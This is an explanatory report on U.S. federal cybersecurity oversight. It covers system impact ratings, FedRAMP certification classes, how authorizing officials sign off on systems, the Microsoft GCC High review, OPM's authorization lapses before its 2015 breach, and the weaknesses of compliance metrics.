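The FAA case comes closest to showing that owners gamed their ratings. The appeals show that owners resisted a higher level, but openly, through a process the agency had set up for the purpose, and some of them may have been right. The earlier absence of high ratings is more suspicious. Suppose each of the 50 systems that ended up high had originally had just a 10 percent chance of a correct rating, independently of the others. The chance that all 50 would be rated too low is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 percent. Separate mistakes are therefore an unlikely explanation, and the owners probably had a reason in common.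 They may have wanted to avoid the cost of a high rating, or they may have honestly believed, for example, that controllers would always be able to manage with backup procedures.

VA officials had a written recommendation and did not follow it, so ignorance cannot fully explain their decision. Their reasons are unknown. TVA's problems look like ordinary neglect by an overworked office.

We also can't infer from these audits how common wrong ratings are across the government, because inspectors general look where they expect trouble or where a failure would be especially serious. In both the FAA and VA cases, pressure for a higher rating came from people who did not run the system day to day. An independent reviewer can catch a mistake without establishing whether it was deliberate, though owners can weaken this check if they can choose a lenient authorizing official.

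### High value assets and critical software

The government has since added other labels on top of the three levels. After the 2015 breach at OPM, OMB had agencies list their "high value assets", the information and systems that most needed protection. Under a December 2018 OMB memorandum, an agency can list a system if its information is of high value to the government or its adversaries, if the agency could not perform its most essential functions in time without it, or if it is critical to the security of civilian agencies as a whole.

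None of these reasons refers to an impact level, so a moderate system can be a high value asset. The high value asset list makes up for two weaknesses of FIPS 199. First, hundreds of systems are rated high, so the rating is a poor guide to which few deserve attention first. Second, an owner who thinks mainly about harm to one agency can overlook a system's value to foreign spies or how many other agencies depend on it.

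The label "critical software" applies to products rather than systems. President Biden's May 2021 executive order on cybersecurity directed NIST to define the term. NIST's definition covers software that can do certain things, such as run with elevated privileges, control access to data, or perform a function critical to trust, like checking passwords. It also covers software that directly depends on a component that can do these things. A password manager at a small agency may sit on a low-impact system and still be critical software, because an attacker who controls it can get into much else.

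The definition of critical software starts from what the software can do, whereas FIPS 199 starts from the information in a system. This makes the definition closer to the way AI developers set capability thresholds. Applying it also requires agencies to know what software they have. In 2025 the Defense Department's inspector general was still recommending that the department identify all the critical and non-critical software it used from outside suppliers. The department had not consistently collected the secure development statements that OMB then required from those suppliers.

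### FedRAMP's four classes

FedRAMP is replacing its low, moderate and high labels for cloud services. The harm from a failure depends on what an agency uses a service for, and the same file storage might hold press releases or informants' names. The old labels made it seem that each service had an impact level of its own.

When FedRAMP asked for comments on new labels, it explained that agencies regularly used services in systems with a higher or lower impact level than the one on the service's label, which FedRAMP encourages. But many people misunderstood what a FedRAMP "authorization" meant. Some federal employees thought they could use any authorized service without their agency's oversight, and some security officials adopted services without reading the security materials.

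FedRAMP first proposed six numbered levels and then settled on four lettered classes, which FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026) lists among the main changes in its May preview. The FedRAMP guidance for agencies describes what each class is normally adequate for:

| Class | Normally adequate for |
|---|---|
| A | Pilots, testing and uses with extremely low or negligible risk |
| B | Most low-impact systems, and some moderate or high ones with compensating controls |
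| C | Most low- and moderate-impact systems, and some high ones with compensating controls |
| D | Most systems at any impact level |

A class describes the amount, frequency and quality of security information a provider promises to give agencies, not how secure the service is. A company with excellent security may choose Class A or B because it does not want to pay for the extra reporting.

Providers choose their own certification class, and FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Class* advises those with agency customers but no certification to start with the lowest class that meets the agency's requirements and suits their business. This is reasonable because the provider is only deciding how much evidence to supply. The agency must still rate its own system and decide whether the evidence is enough for its use of the service. The same advice about impact levels would encourage owners to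 rate their systems too low.

FedRAMP (2026) is phasing in the change. It scheduled applications under its newer process to open on August 3, 2026, for Class A and on August 31 for Classes B and C, and planned a Class D pilot for late in the year. Services certified under the older process could adopt the new rules from July 2026 but do not have to until 2027.

Agencies may keep thinking in terms of the old low, moderate and high levels. The guidance tells them not to treat the new classes as one-for-one replacements for those levels. Yet FedRAMP's own July announcement said that Class C "replaces the FedRAMP Moderate impact level", which a busy agency could easily read as a one-for-one replacement.

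## How an official authorizes a system to operate

After a team has rated a system, put its controls in place and had an assessor test them, the authorizing official decides whether the agency can accept the remaining weaknesses. A thorough process "almost always identifies significant issues", according to the OPM inspector general's *Audit of the U.S. Office of Personnel Management’s Security Assessment and Authorization* (2017). The official's signature therefore means that a particular person has looked at the known weaknesses and agreed to let the system run, not that the system is secure.

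### The package and the decision

The official bases the decision on an authorization package, which contains the security plan, the assessment report, and the plan of action and milestones. The security plan should describe the system's hardware, software and connections, and explain how the team has met each control or why it does not apply. The plan of action should list a date, a responsible office and a funding source for each repair.

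A mistake in one document can lead to mistakes in the next. OPM's 2016 security plan for its main network left out information about hardware, software and minor systems, and marked several relevant controls "not applicable". The assessors worked from that plan with too little time, and OPM's Office of Inspector General concluded that the faulty tests had probably kept them from finding some vulnerabilities. OPM then failed to properly track the weaknesses the assessors did find. An official who relied on the package would have seen fewer problems than the network had.

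The official can authorize the system for a full term, traditionally three years, authorize it with conditions or for a shorter term, or refuse. OPM's technology office authorized the network for one year because it knew that the package had problems. Military officials commonly grant between one and three years, according to Carroll. A program with only one year of guaranteed funding may get a one-year authorization because the official doubts that the program could pay for security afterwards. When the term ends, the team must apply again unless the agency monitors the system well enough to keep its authorization in effect.

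Residual risk is the risk that remains once the controls are in place, and an official accepts it by deciding that running the system is worth it. Suppose the deputy commissioner at the disability benefits agency learns that, until a repair in six months, departed employees' accounts will stay open for weeks after they leave. The security staff estimate a 1 in 200 chance that someone uses one of these accounts to steal payments, with a likely loss of $600,000. The expected loss is $3,000. If keeping the old payment system for another six months would cost $1 million, the deputy commissioner should sign the authorization.

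This reasoning covers only weaknesses that somebody has found and written down. It also leaves out who bears the loss. If a thief redirects the payments, some claimants who had no say in the decision will miss their rent.

### Why officials hesitate and managers hurry

Authorizing officials answer for breaches but not for delays, so refusing, asking for more documents or putting off the decision is safer for them than signing quickly. Delay can do serious harm. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because fixes for known software problems were waiting for authorization. The belief is hard to check, but if it is right, no authorizing official would have had to answer for the deaths.

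Program managers want the official to sign quickly because their superiors judge them on delivery. The contractor is paid for the features in the contract and may resist an expensive redesign for security. Contracts often make this worse. In a 2021 GAO review that Carroll cites, three of five weapons programs had signed contracts without cybersecurity process requirements, so contractors learned what the official wanted only after work had begun.

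In Carroll's drone scenario, the manager of a swarm that depends on AI asks the official to sign once the most important controls are in place. The official insists on all of them, fearing that the program will do no more security work once it is authorized. This frustrates the manager, but the fear is reasonable, because the official's leverage comes mostly from being able to withhold the signature.

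Officials also have little time. One official may be responsible for hundreds of systems with a handful of staff, and cannot know the technology in all of them. Officials therefore accept complete, familiar-looking paperwork in place of evidence of security. Carroll reports that a package that "looks right" gets through review more easily, whatever the state of the system. In the drone scenario, the contractor could supply live output from automated tools but writes conventional documents because assessors expect them. Those documents may be out of date by the time the official reads them.

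Nobody knows how long authorization usually takes. Carroll searched public and internal government repositories for baseline data and found none, either for the whole process or for any stage. Managers count from the contract award and officials count from the arrival of a complete package, so they can give very different figures for the same system and both be accurate. A cybersecurity firm surveyed 20 of its own projects and found that some took as long as 36 months, but one firm's projects are a poor guide to the government as a whole.

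Congress has started to put pressure on slow officials. Section 1521 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires the military to set deadlines, hear appeals, justify delays in writing and report to Congress on its decisions. Carroll thinks this begins to correct the bias toward caution. It could also push officials to approve systems carelessly, because a missed deadline is obvious at once, while a careless approval may cause no trouble for years, and the official may have moved on by then.

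### Shopping for an official

The Department of the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen authorizing officials, for areas such as aircraft, finance and space operations. Drones that guard a base might fall under the official for aircraft or the one for security forces. There is no central directory of these officials, and at least one program found an official with a backlog of more than a year.

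Programs therefore look for any official who has the authority and the time. Carroll says this unintentionally encourages them to seek out officials known for wanting less documentation or judging risk less strictly. People in the field call this "authorizing official shopping". Carroll blames it mainly on scarcity and secrecy, and has no figures on how often programs choose officials for their leniency.

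A program could improve its chances of authorization by trying even a few officials in turn. Suppose five officials could each authorize a system, and each independently has a 20 percent chance of accepting a weak package. A program that can try all five has a 67 percent chance of getting the package accepted (1 − 0.8^5). The real chance is probably lower, because each attempt takes months and officials may hear about earlier refusals.

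Carroll recommends that agencies publish what each official may authorize and which controls they consider critical. This would save honest programs a lot of time, but it would also help other programs seek out the least demanding official, unless the officials first agreed on a common minimum.

### What assessors know and who pays them

Officials depend heavily on assessors, whose methods range from physical inspections to phone calls. A good assessor needs to understand current threats, the software and what the system is for. Carroll finds that few people have these skills and also know the federal procedure. Assessors ask for hardware documents that make no sense for a cloud system, and struggle with "containers", a standard way to package software so that it runs the same on different machines.

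An assessor of AI systems should also have the expertise to examine a model's training data, how the model runs and where its decisions change. This work is nothing like completing a compliance package. In Carroll's scenario, an assessor with no experience of AI has a week or two to review the drone system. Some of the documents the assessor requests cannot exist for a model of that kind. The engineers spend weeks rewriting their answers in compliance language, and the assessment ends with little study of threats specific to AI. The scenario doesn't show how common such reviews are.

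The assessor's independence is a separate problem, because a cloud company that wants FedRAMP's approval hires and pays the firm that assesses it. An assessor who upsets a client can lose the next contract, although the General Services Administration (GSA), which houses FedRAMP, told ProPublica that the payment arrangement creates no "inherent conflict of interest" for auditors who meet professional standards.

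### Using another agency's work

If one agency has examined a system properly, others should be able to reuse the results. Federal staff call this reciprocity, and it often fails in the military. Officials want different controls and forms, even for similar systems. They also restrict access to their authorization packages so tightly that other programs may not know a useful one exists. An official who relies on another's work also takes on risk for little reward. Programs often give up and build a new package, so, as Carroll notes, they repeat the work on top of the effort they spent trying to reuse it.

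FedRAMP was meant to solve this for cloud services, and Congress told agencies in the fiscal 2023 defense act to presume that FedRAMP assessments are adequate. But one agency still has to go first as a service's sponsor, paying for work that benefits the others. Some agencies told GAO that they wanted new cloud services but were unwilling to sponsor them because they would have to hire staff or contractors to do it.

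Reuse also spreads any mistakes in the original review. GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019) examined authorizations at four agencies and found that none had consistently completed the key parts of the process. GAO also surveyed 24 agencies, whose authorizations through FedRAMP had more than doubled in two years. Fifteen reported sometimes bypassing the program. One of them used 90 cloud services that had not gone through FedRAMP, and the other 14 used 157 in total.

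OMB required agencies to use FedRAMP but did not monitor them effectively. It has since told them to send FedRAMP their authorization letters, and FedRAMP's preview rules (2026) keep that requirement. FedRAMP now calls its approval a "certification" to avoid confusion with an agency's authorization to operate, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). The two were easy to confuse in the case of one Microsoft product, where each seemed to justify the other.

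### Microsoft's GCC High

Government Community Cloud High, or GCC High, is a set of Microsoft services, including email and Teams, for sensitive government information. A leak of some of that information would meet the FIPS 199 definition of high impact. In March 2026 ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, published an investigation of how GCC High got its FedRAMP authorization, based on internal memos, emails, meeting minutes, and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

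The Justice Department went first. After an outside firm assessed GCC High, the department did its own evaluation. Its deputy chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, authorized the product in early 2020 and soon deployed it across the department. FedRAMP's public marketplace then listed GCC High as "in process". FedRAMP began its own review that April, and other agencies could use the product in the meantime.

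The reviewers asked for data flow diagrams, which show the path that information takes from server to server and where software encrypts and decrypts it. Anyone who intercepts data on an unencrypted part of the path can read it. Microsoft said that drawing the diagrams for every service would be too difficult, so the reviewers suggested starting with the email service, Exchange Online. Months later the company sent a paper that discussed its encryption strategy but did not show where encryption happened. Former reviewers said that Amazon and Google routinely provided this kind of detail.

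According to one former reviewer, Microsoft's paid assessors, Coalfire and its successor Kratos, told FedRAMP privately in 2020 that they too could not get complete information. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share such concerns in confidence because they might not want to criticize a client in an official report. Kratos denied that it would ever approve a product it could not fully vet, and said Microsoft had submitted all the required diagrams. Coalfire did not answer the reporters' questions. GSA said that assessors should report such problems formally so that the company can fix them.

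In October 2023 FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, ended the review and told Microsoft it would have to start again. His staff had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions, but still did not have the diagrams. That is about twelve weeks of full-time work for one person, so most of the three and a half years was evidently spent waiting.

Microsoft and the Justice Department objected at a meeting that December. John Bergin, who represented Microsoft, argued that FedRAMP should essentially accept what Justice and the assessor had already found, and Rogers supported him. Bergin later pointed out that FedRAMP approves the assessment firms, so if it distrusted one, it should have raised the problem with that firm. This is a fair criticism of the program's design, but FedRAMP still lacked the missing information, which the assessors reportedly couldn't get either.

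A new director, Pete Waterman, restarted the review in 2024 with a different team, which set aside the argument about diagrams and looked at other evidence. The team reviewed only two of the product's many services. It found fundamental problems with how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how promptly it fixed them, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture."

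FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway, on December 26, 2024. According to the team's summary, which ProPublica reviewed, the team thought it better to authorize the product with conditions and continued oversight because a refusal would affect several agencies that had already adopted it. In an attached report, FedRAMP warned agencies of unknown risks and told them to study the package carefully.

Microsoft told ProPublica that it had provided "comprehensive documentation" throughout, fixed problems where possible and since met the conditions. It said FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams and that it had found other ways to share the information. It also said it had never received the team's final criticisms. GSA did not answer questions about GCC High. It said FedRAMP's role is to make sure agencies have enough information to judge the risk, not to decide whether a service is secure enough.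 GCC High is a difficult case even by that narrower test, because the reviewers' main complaint was a lack of information.

None of this proves that GCC High is insecure. The Chinese hackers who stole senior officials' emails in 2023 broke into GCC, a cheaper Microsoft product that FedRAMP had already authorized. But the Justice Department later learned that Microsoft used engineers based in China to maintain its government cloud systems, including GCC High. The written security plan did not mention these engineers, although the department barred foreigners from such work unless it granted a waiver. Microsoft said it had told Justice officials before 2020, and it has ended the practice.

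There is also a reasonable case for the authorization, because agencies already depended on the product and an agreement with conditions gave FedRAMP some power to demand improvements. That power is only useful if someone checks whether Microsoft is meeting the conditions.

### FedRAMP with half the budget

FedRAMP's budget fell from $22 million to $11 million in fiscal 2025, with $10 million planned for 2026, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA launches second phase of FedRAMP 20x backed by OMB* (2025). The program lost about 50 people that year. It had 20 in July and 28 by September, and Waterman hoped to reach 43. After the first cuts, a GSA spokesperson said FedRAMP was "steadfast, operational" and still a priority, according to MeriTalk's *Program Shrinking to Core Feds, Monitoring Meetings Canceled*.

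The smaller staff approved services much faster. FedRAMP (2025) later described itself as "operating in crisis" at the start of that fiscal year, when companies waited more than a year, and sometimes nearly two, for a final decision. By July 2025 it typically reviewed an agency's authorization in less than five weeks (FedRAMP, 2025), and GSA (2025) announced that the year's approvals had already more than doubled the previous year's total.

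FedRAMP credits a new approach for its faster approvals, but people who have worked there told ProPublica that the program had become little more than a rubber stamp. The queue would shrink in either case, so speed alone can't show which explanation is right. To find out, one would have to re-examine a sample of the approved services for problems the reviewers missed.

### Eleven systems at the personnel agency

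The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) holds the personnel records of federal employees, and in 2014 it also ran the background investigations for security clearances. That year, 11 of the 21 OPM systems due for authorization missed the deadline. Those 11 were 23 percent of the agency's 47 major systems, according to the OPM inspector general's *Federal Information Security Management Act Audit FY 2014* (2014).

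The problem was worse than it would seem from the number of systems. Two of the 11 were support systems that hosted more than 65 percent of all the systems OPM operated itself, so a weakness in either could affect most of the agency. Two others belonged to the office that handled background investigations. Five belonged to the chief information officer, who was responsible for security across the agency. The inspector general's office co-owned one.

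The auditors blamed the offices that owned the systems. Many of these offices started the authorization process too late or did not budget for the contractors they needed. They had to pay for authorizations themselves and faced "no consequences" for operating without them. The auditors recommended that OPM include valid authorizations in owners' performance standards, and that its director consider shutting down systems that lacked one. The technology office replied that it would keep authorizations current and avoid interrupting OPM's work. It denied that the lapses amounted to a "material weakness", the auditors' most serious category.

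Esser told Congress in June 2015 that OPM had shut down none of the systems (*Statement of Michael R. Esser*, 2015). By then hackers had stolen the personnel records of about 4.2 million people and a much larger collection of background investigation files. A speaker at a U.S. House hearing said the breach happened one month after the auditors' report.

OPM's director explained the decision that same month in *Statement of The Honorable Katherine Archuleta* (Archuleta, 2015). She said shutting down the systems would have meant "that retirees would not get paid" and that the agency could not issue new security clearances. This argument is strong for some of the 11 systems but weak for the one that the inspector general's office co-owned, which tracked audit recommendations and collected no personal information. OPM could have shut down that system, or another like it, to show other owners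 that the threat was real.

Archuleta also told the senators that only one of the 11 authorizations was still expired. OPM had extended the others or granted limited ones. In April 2015 the technology office had extended every authorization that had expired or would expire by the end of fiscal 2016, on the grounds that it was about to move everything to new data centers. An extension changes the expiry date without giving the official any new information about the system. The auditors did not accept extensions as a substitute for valid authorizations, and the OPM Office of the Inspector General found that up to 23 major systems lacked one in fiscal 2015.

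OPM later abandoned the move. In 2016 it began an "authorization sprint", originally planned for 30 days, and worked through 28 systems. Many of the authorization packages lacked critical parts, and OPM acknowledged that it had aimed for an initial level of compliance. Its new chief information officer, Dave DeVries, objected that the auditors had not seen all the documents, according to FCW's *OPM's IT authorization process a 'material weakness,' IG says* (2017).

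The evidence doesn't show that authorizing systems on time would have prevented the breaches. The inspector general's office acknowledged that a system without a valid authorization is not necessarily insecure, only more likely to have undiscovered weaknesses. Archuleta said the hackers had stolen the login details of privileged users, and Esser testified that none of OPM's 47 major applications required staff to log in with an identity card. The auditors already knew about that weakness. A proper authorization would have required a senior official either to have it fixed or to accept the risk in their own name.

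### Why refusal stops being credible

FedRAMP and OPM both had the power to deny authorization, but by the time they considered using it, people already depended on the systems.

Suppose a cloud service is worth $2 million a year more to an agency than the next best option. If its weaknesses cause an expected loss of $4 million a year, the official should refuse it. Now suppose the agency has already adopted the service, and leaving would cost $15 million in data transfers, retraining and disruption, or $3 million a year over five years. Refusal now makes sense only if the expected loss exceeds $5 million a year, so the official should keep the service even though its weaknesses are the same.

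Let b be the yearly benefit of a service over the alternative, s the cost of leaving the service, and T the number of years over which the agency spreads that cost. Refusal is justified when the expected yearly loss exceeds b before adoption, or b + s/T afterwards. The official is behaving sensibly in both cases, but it was a mistake to let the cost of leaving grow before anyone had decided whether to authorize the service.

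Replacing a system can be very expensive. In 2016, after the breaches, the Defense Department began building a replacement for OPM's background investigation systems, which it expected to finish in 2019. According to *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), testimony from a GAO director, the department spent $2.4 billion on the new and old systems through fiscal 2024 and does not expect to retire the old infrastructure until fiscal 2028.

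Each new customer makes FedRAMP less likely to refuse authorization, so a company that understands this has less reason to answer difficult questions. There is no evidence that Microsoft dragged out its review for this purpose, and Bergin complained to a Justice official that the delay was keeping the company from selling GCC High "full sail". But Microsoft could keep gaining customers without finishing the review, which weakened FedRAMP's position whatever the company intended.

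One remedy is to limit how many people can use a system before the official decides. Another is to create penalties less drastic than a shutdown, so that officials can actually impose them. The auditors proposed one such penalty when they suggested judging OPM's system owners partly on their authorizations. Carroll suggests paying contractors more for responding quickly to threats, and giving managers and contractors security report cards that follow them to later jobs. FedRAMP could also have let existing customers keep GCC High while barring new ones, which would have cost Microsoft sales without cutting off the Justice Department's email.

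Agencies are now adopting AI services through FedRAMP. In *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, Dudley (2026) compares this with the earlier rush to the cloud and warns that cheap or free offers from technology companies have costs. The Trump administration has negotiated discounts on AI tools for agencies. Discounts make a service more attractive at first, but leaving becomes expensive once staff have built their work around it.

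Perplexity, an AI search company, was the first to complete FedRAMP's new process at Class C, roughly the old moderate level (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*). OpenAI's ChatGPT had a pilot certification at the same level, and Google's Gemini for Government had one at Class B. Unlike GCC High in its early years, these products had at least passed a pilot review. FedRAMP said in November 2026 that products with pilot certifications were already in "wide-scale usage across government", but that it did not have the data to demonstrate this. Without such data, it would be hard for FedRAMP to estimate how much disruption withdrawing one of these products would cause.

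## Checkbox compliance and what the measures showed

OMB and Congress cannot inspect thousands of federal systems themselves, so they ask agencies to report indirect measures of security. In the early years, one of the most important measures was the share of systems that an official had authorized to operate.

OMB had good reasons to count authorizations. The 2002 act does not require them, but properly authorizing a system involves much of the work the act does require. OMB had also noticed that most security weaknesses turned up in systems that nobody had authorized or whose authorization was out of date.

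Once OMB judged agencies by the share of their systems that were authorized, agencies could raise that share by securing more systems and testing them properly. They could also authorize systems on weaker evidence, count temporary approvals as full ones, or leave unauthorized systems off the inventory. An agency with 60 authorized systems out of 100 reports 60 percent. If it leaves 20 of the unauthorized systems off its inventory, it reports 75 percent (60 / 80) without making any system safer.

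Congress also graded agencies. Tom Davis, a former congressman and the principal author of the 2002 act, praised the State Department's grade at an October 2009 hearing (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *More Security, Less Waste*, 2010). He said State had done well "not just because they checked the right boxes", which suggests that checking boxes could do much to raise an agency's grade.

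### How the count rose

The 24 largest agencies reported that they had authorized 47 percent of their systems in fiscal 2002 and 62 percent in fiscal 2003. Dacey (2004) presented these figures to Congress for GAO in *Continued Efforts Needed to Sustain Progress in Implementing Statutory Requirements*, and noted that the agencies' data needed independent validation. GAO's *Agencies Need to Implement Consistent Processes in Authorizing Systems for Operation* (2004), published that June with newer figures, put the 2002 share at 48 percent. Some agencies' figures changed sharply.

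| Share of systems authorized | 2002 | 2003 | First half of 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 agencies | 48% | 62% | 63% |
| Office of Personnel Management | 0% | 91% | 94% |
| National Science Foundation | 30% | 95% | 95% |
| Social Security Administration | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Defense | 55% | 80% | 77% |
| Agriculture | 8% | 14% | 0% |
| Housing and Urban Development | 72% | 9% | 0% |

OPM, which suffered the 2015 breach, went from authorizing none of its systems to authorizing 91 percent in one year. Its inspector general recommended a procedure to ensure the officials who signed the authorizations had reviewed all the documented findings.

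In 2004, the Departments of Agriculture and of Housing and Urban Development reported no authorized systems because their officials doubted the quality of their own process. The departments would have looked better if those officials had not disclosed their doubts.

The total number of systems was also uncertain. Only 13 of the 24 agencies said in their 2003 reports that they had finished their inventories, and the inspectors general at three of those 13 disagreed. Six inspectors general also disagreed with their agencies about the number of authorized systems, partly because some authorizations were out of date.

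### What GAO found behind the signatures

GAO asked the 24 agencies what they required before authorizing a system. All of them said they required a current risk assessment, and nearly all said they required a signed statement of the risk the authorizing official was accepting.

GAO then examined the authorization documents for 32 critical systems at the Departments of Commerce and Energy, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and NASA. It chose these agencies mainly because they reported high shares of authorized systems, so the results do not represent the whole government and, if anything, are probably better than average.

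| What the documents showed | Systems |
|---|---|
| Current risk assessment | 23 of 32 |
| Current security plan | 26 of 32 |
| Tested controls | 22 of 32 |
| Contingency plan | 19 of 32 |
| Tested contingency plan | 8 of the 19 with a plan |
| Plan to fix known weaknesses | 17 of the 21 that needed one |
| Residual risk identified | 17 of 32 |

Only a quarter of the 32 systems had a tested contingency plan. The last row most undermines the idea that authorization is a decision. For 15 systems, the documents did not identify the risk the official was accepting, so a signature could not show that the official had weighed it.

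All four agencies tracked how many authorizations they had completed, but only Commerce had a routine way to check their quality, a checklist for reviewing the content of the documents. The inspector general still found cases at Commerce in which staff had certified systems without evidence of testing.

Agencies also disagreed about what counted as an authorization. Under NIST's procedure at the time, an official who found a system's risk unacceptable could still issue an "interim" authorization if the agency badly needed the system and could fix the problems soon. The Defense Department included interim authorizations in its total, reasoning that they were still management approvals to operate, while the National Science Foundation left them out.

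OMB's instructions for fiscal 2003 had not covered whether agencies should count only full authorizations. OMB representatives told GAO that they should, and GAO recommended that OMB put this in its guidance. Without that guidance, an official could decide that a system was too risky for full authorization and still improve the agency's score by letting it run.

### 95,000 pages at the State Department

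In October 2009, John Streufert, the State Department's chief information security officer, told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that State had spent $133 million over six years on authorization studies for 150 major systems. The studies ran to 95,000 pages and filled 50 feet of shelves. The paperwork for one system, about 2,000 pages in binders, sat on a dolly at the hearing.

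This comes to about $890,000 and 630 pages per system. If each system went through two three-year cycles, each cycle cost roughly $440,000. Senator Thomas Carper, who chaired the hearing, gave a lower figure for State's reports, $38 million over three years. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless Carper and Streufert were counting different work. Carper put the cost across the government at $1.3 billion a year.

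Streufert calculated that State's reports had cost about $1,400 per page. That figure makes the work sound more absurd than it was, because agencies have to assess risks and test controls before they can describe the results. Streufert called the reports "extraordinarily accurate but out of date within days". Producing a third set of documents for the system on the dolly would take eight months, even though State already collected much of the same data every 2 to 15 days.

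Vivek Kundra, then the federal chief information officer, said the files were "far more secure than the very systems they are supposed to protect." But he also defended authorization as a way to hold owners accountable. He compared it to the checks before an airplane's first flight, which the crew needs even though it still has to watch the instruments during flight.

Streufert (2010), in *Federal Information Security*, made a similar distinction the following March, calling the 2002 act "game-changing" but criticizing the manual compliance checks agencies used to carry it out. By then the State Department was supplementing those checks with risk scores from automated scans.

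Greg Wilshusen of GAO explained at the 2009 hearing why agencies kept collecting numbers of limited use. OMB's measures mostly tracked whether an agency had put a control in place, not how well it worked, and agencies concentrated on what they had to report. For example, OMB had been asking whether an agency had a program for installing security patches. An agency could truthfully say yes even if it left a serious flaw open for six months. Kundra proposed the better question of how long the agency took to install patches.

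### From yes-or-no answers to maturity levels

After the 2014 act told inspectors general to assess effectiveness, they needed a different kind of measure. Their guidance had consisted largely of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agency had trained its staff in security. Between 2015 and 2017, their council, CIGIE, worked with OMB and others to replace these with five maturity levels:

1. Ad hoc: the agency reacts to problems without formal policies.
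2. Defined: it has written policies but does not follow them consistently.
3. Consistently implemented: it follows its policies but lacks measures of how well they work.
4. Managed and measurable: it measures how well they work and makes changes accordingly.
5. Optimized: the policies are routine, and the agency regularly updates them as threats and needs change.

Inspectors general assign a level to each of five functions (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) and then rate the whole program "effective" or "not effective". OMB normally treats level 4 as the minimum for an effective program. This evaluation is more demanding than counting signatures, but it measures how an agency manages security rather than whether an attacker could break in, and the agency might be measuring the wrong things.

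GAO's *OMB Should Improve Information Security Performance Metrics* (2024) reports that the 23 large civilian agencies had authorized 5,959 of their 6,218 systems in fiscal 2022, more than 95 percent. By that older measure they had nearly succeeded, but inspectors general rated only 8 of the 23 agencies' programs effective that year, the most in any year from 2017 to 2022. The Social Security Administration was not one of the eight, although it had reported that all its systems were authorized from 2002 to 2004.

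CIGIE's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Capstone Report, Fiscal Years 2020–2023* (2024) found that a higher share of agencies, about 60 percent, had effective programs throughout those four years. This is mainly because CIGIE also counted about 60 small and independent agencies, which received much better ratings than the 24 large ones. If about 8 of the large agencies had effective programs, the overall figure implies that about 42 of the small ones, or 70 percent, did too.

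The 60 percent figure therefore mostly reflects small agencies. CIGIE suggested that large agencies may find it harder to apply the same controls across many divisions, but considered their success crucial because of their size, missions and complexity.

### How the same scores could get different verdicts

OMB advised inspectors general to rate a program effective if at least three of its five functions reached level 4, but allowed them to use their own judgment. GAO's *OMB Should Update Inspector General Reporting Guidance to Increase Rating Consistency* (2022) lists the fiscal 2020 scores, including these:

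| | Identify | Protect | Detect | Respond | Recover | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Effective |
| Energy | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | Effective |
| Homeland Security | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | Effective |
| Justice | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | Not effective |
| OPM | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | Not effective |

EPA scored no higher than Justice on any function and lower on two, but only EPA was rated effective. EPA's inspector general considered level 3 good enough and did not test for anything higher. Energy's inspector general took other audits into account and had found no systemic problems. Justice needed only one more function at level 4 to meet OMB's threshold, but got the same rating as OPM, whose program was much weaker.

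If every inspector general had followed OMB's advice, the published scores would have led them to rate four programs effective in 2020, four in 2021 and seven in 2022. They actually rated seven, five and eight effective. The improvement in 2022 looks larger under OMB's advice, but OMB changed the test that year, cutting the number of metrics from 57 to 20. CIGIE found that effective ratings rose by 12 percent among large agencies and fell by 9 percent among small ones, and linked both changes to the shorter list.

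The scoring changed again in 2023. Inspectors general had previously given each area of security the level that appeared most often among its metrics. In CIGIE's example, an agency gets level 2 on three metrics and level 4 on the other four, so its rating is 4. Under the new method, inspectors general start from the average, which is about 3.1 here. The agency's score falls by almost a full level without any change in its security.

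Scores also depended on which parts of an agency were evaluated. Homeland Security's scores for identifying risks and detecting incidents rose from level 1 in 2019 to level 4 in 2020. Its inspector general had left the Coast Guard out of the 2020 evaluation after the Coast Guard began sending its security reports to the Defense Department. This removed the reporting problems from the department's score, whether or not anyone had fixed them.

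GAO asked OMB to explain when inspectors general should depart from its advice and to add grades between "effective" and "not effective". OMB refused, arguing that inspectors general need flexibility because agencies have different missions and resources. That argument is reasonable for judging each agency separately, but the flexibility makes the yearly count of effective programs hard to interpret.

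When GAO surveyed the large agencies, 12 of 24 technology offices and 10 of 23 inspectors general said the metrics they use did not always accurately evaluate a security program. One agency gave a hypothetical example in which nine systems have one encrypted server each, and a tenth has 100,000 devices that hold sensitive data without encryption. An agency with those systems could report that 90 percent of them encrypt stored data, although only 9 of its 100,009 devices do, or less than 0.01 percent.

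### Did better scores go with fewer breaches?

A simple comparison shows no relationship between the ratings and the number of incidents that civilian agencies reported.

| Fiscal year | Effective programs, of 23 | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 6 | 35,277 |
| 2018 | 6 | 31,107 |
| 2019 | 5 | 28,581 |
| 2020 | 7 | 30,819 |
| 2021 | 5 | 32,543 |
| 2022 | 8 | 30,659 |

The correlation between the two columns is about −0.04, which is practically zero. But six years are far too few to rule out a real effect, and more years of the same data would not help much.

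The main problem is that agencies can report only the incidents they find. Suppose an agency suffers 100 intrusions a year and detects 30 percent of them, so it reports 30. It then improves its security, which halves the intrusions to 50 and raises its detection rate to 80 percent. It now reports 40, so its record looks a third worse even though the agency is much safer. This matters in practice because detection was the function on which large agencies scored lowest in 2022.

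Attackers also choose their targets, so an agency with valuable secrets may have excellent defenses and still suffer more breaches than one with little worth stealing. And a simple count of incidents treats a lost phone the same as the theft of millions of personnel records.

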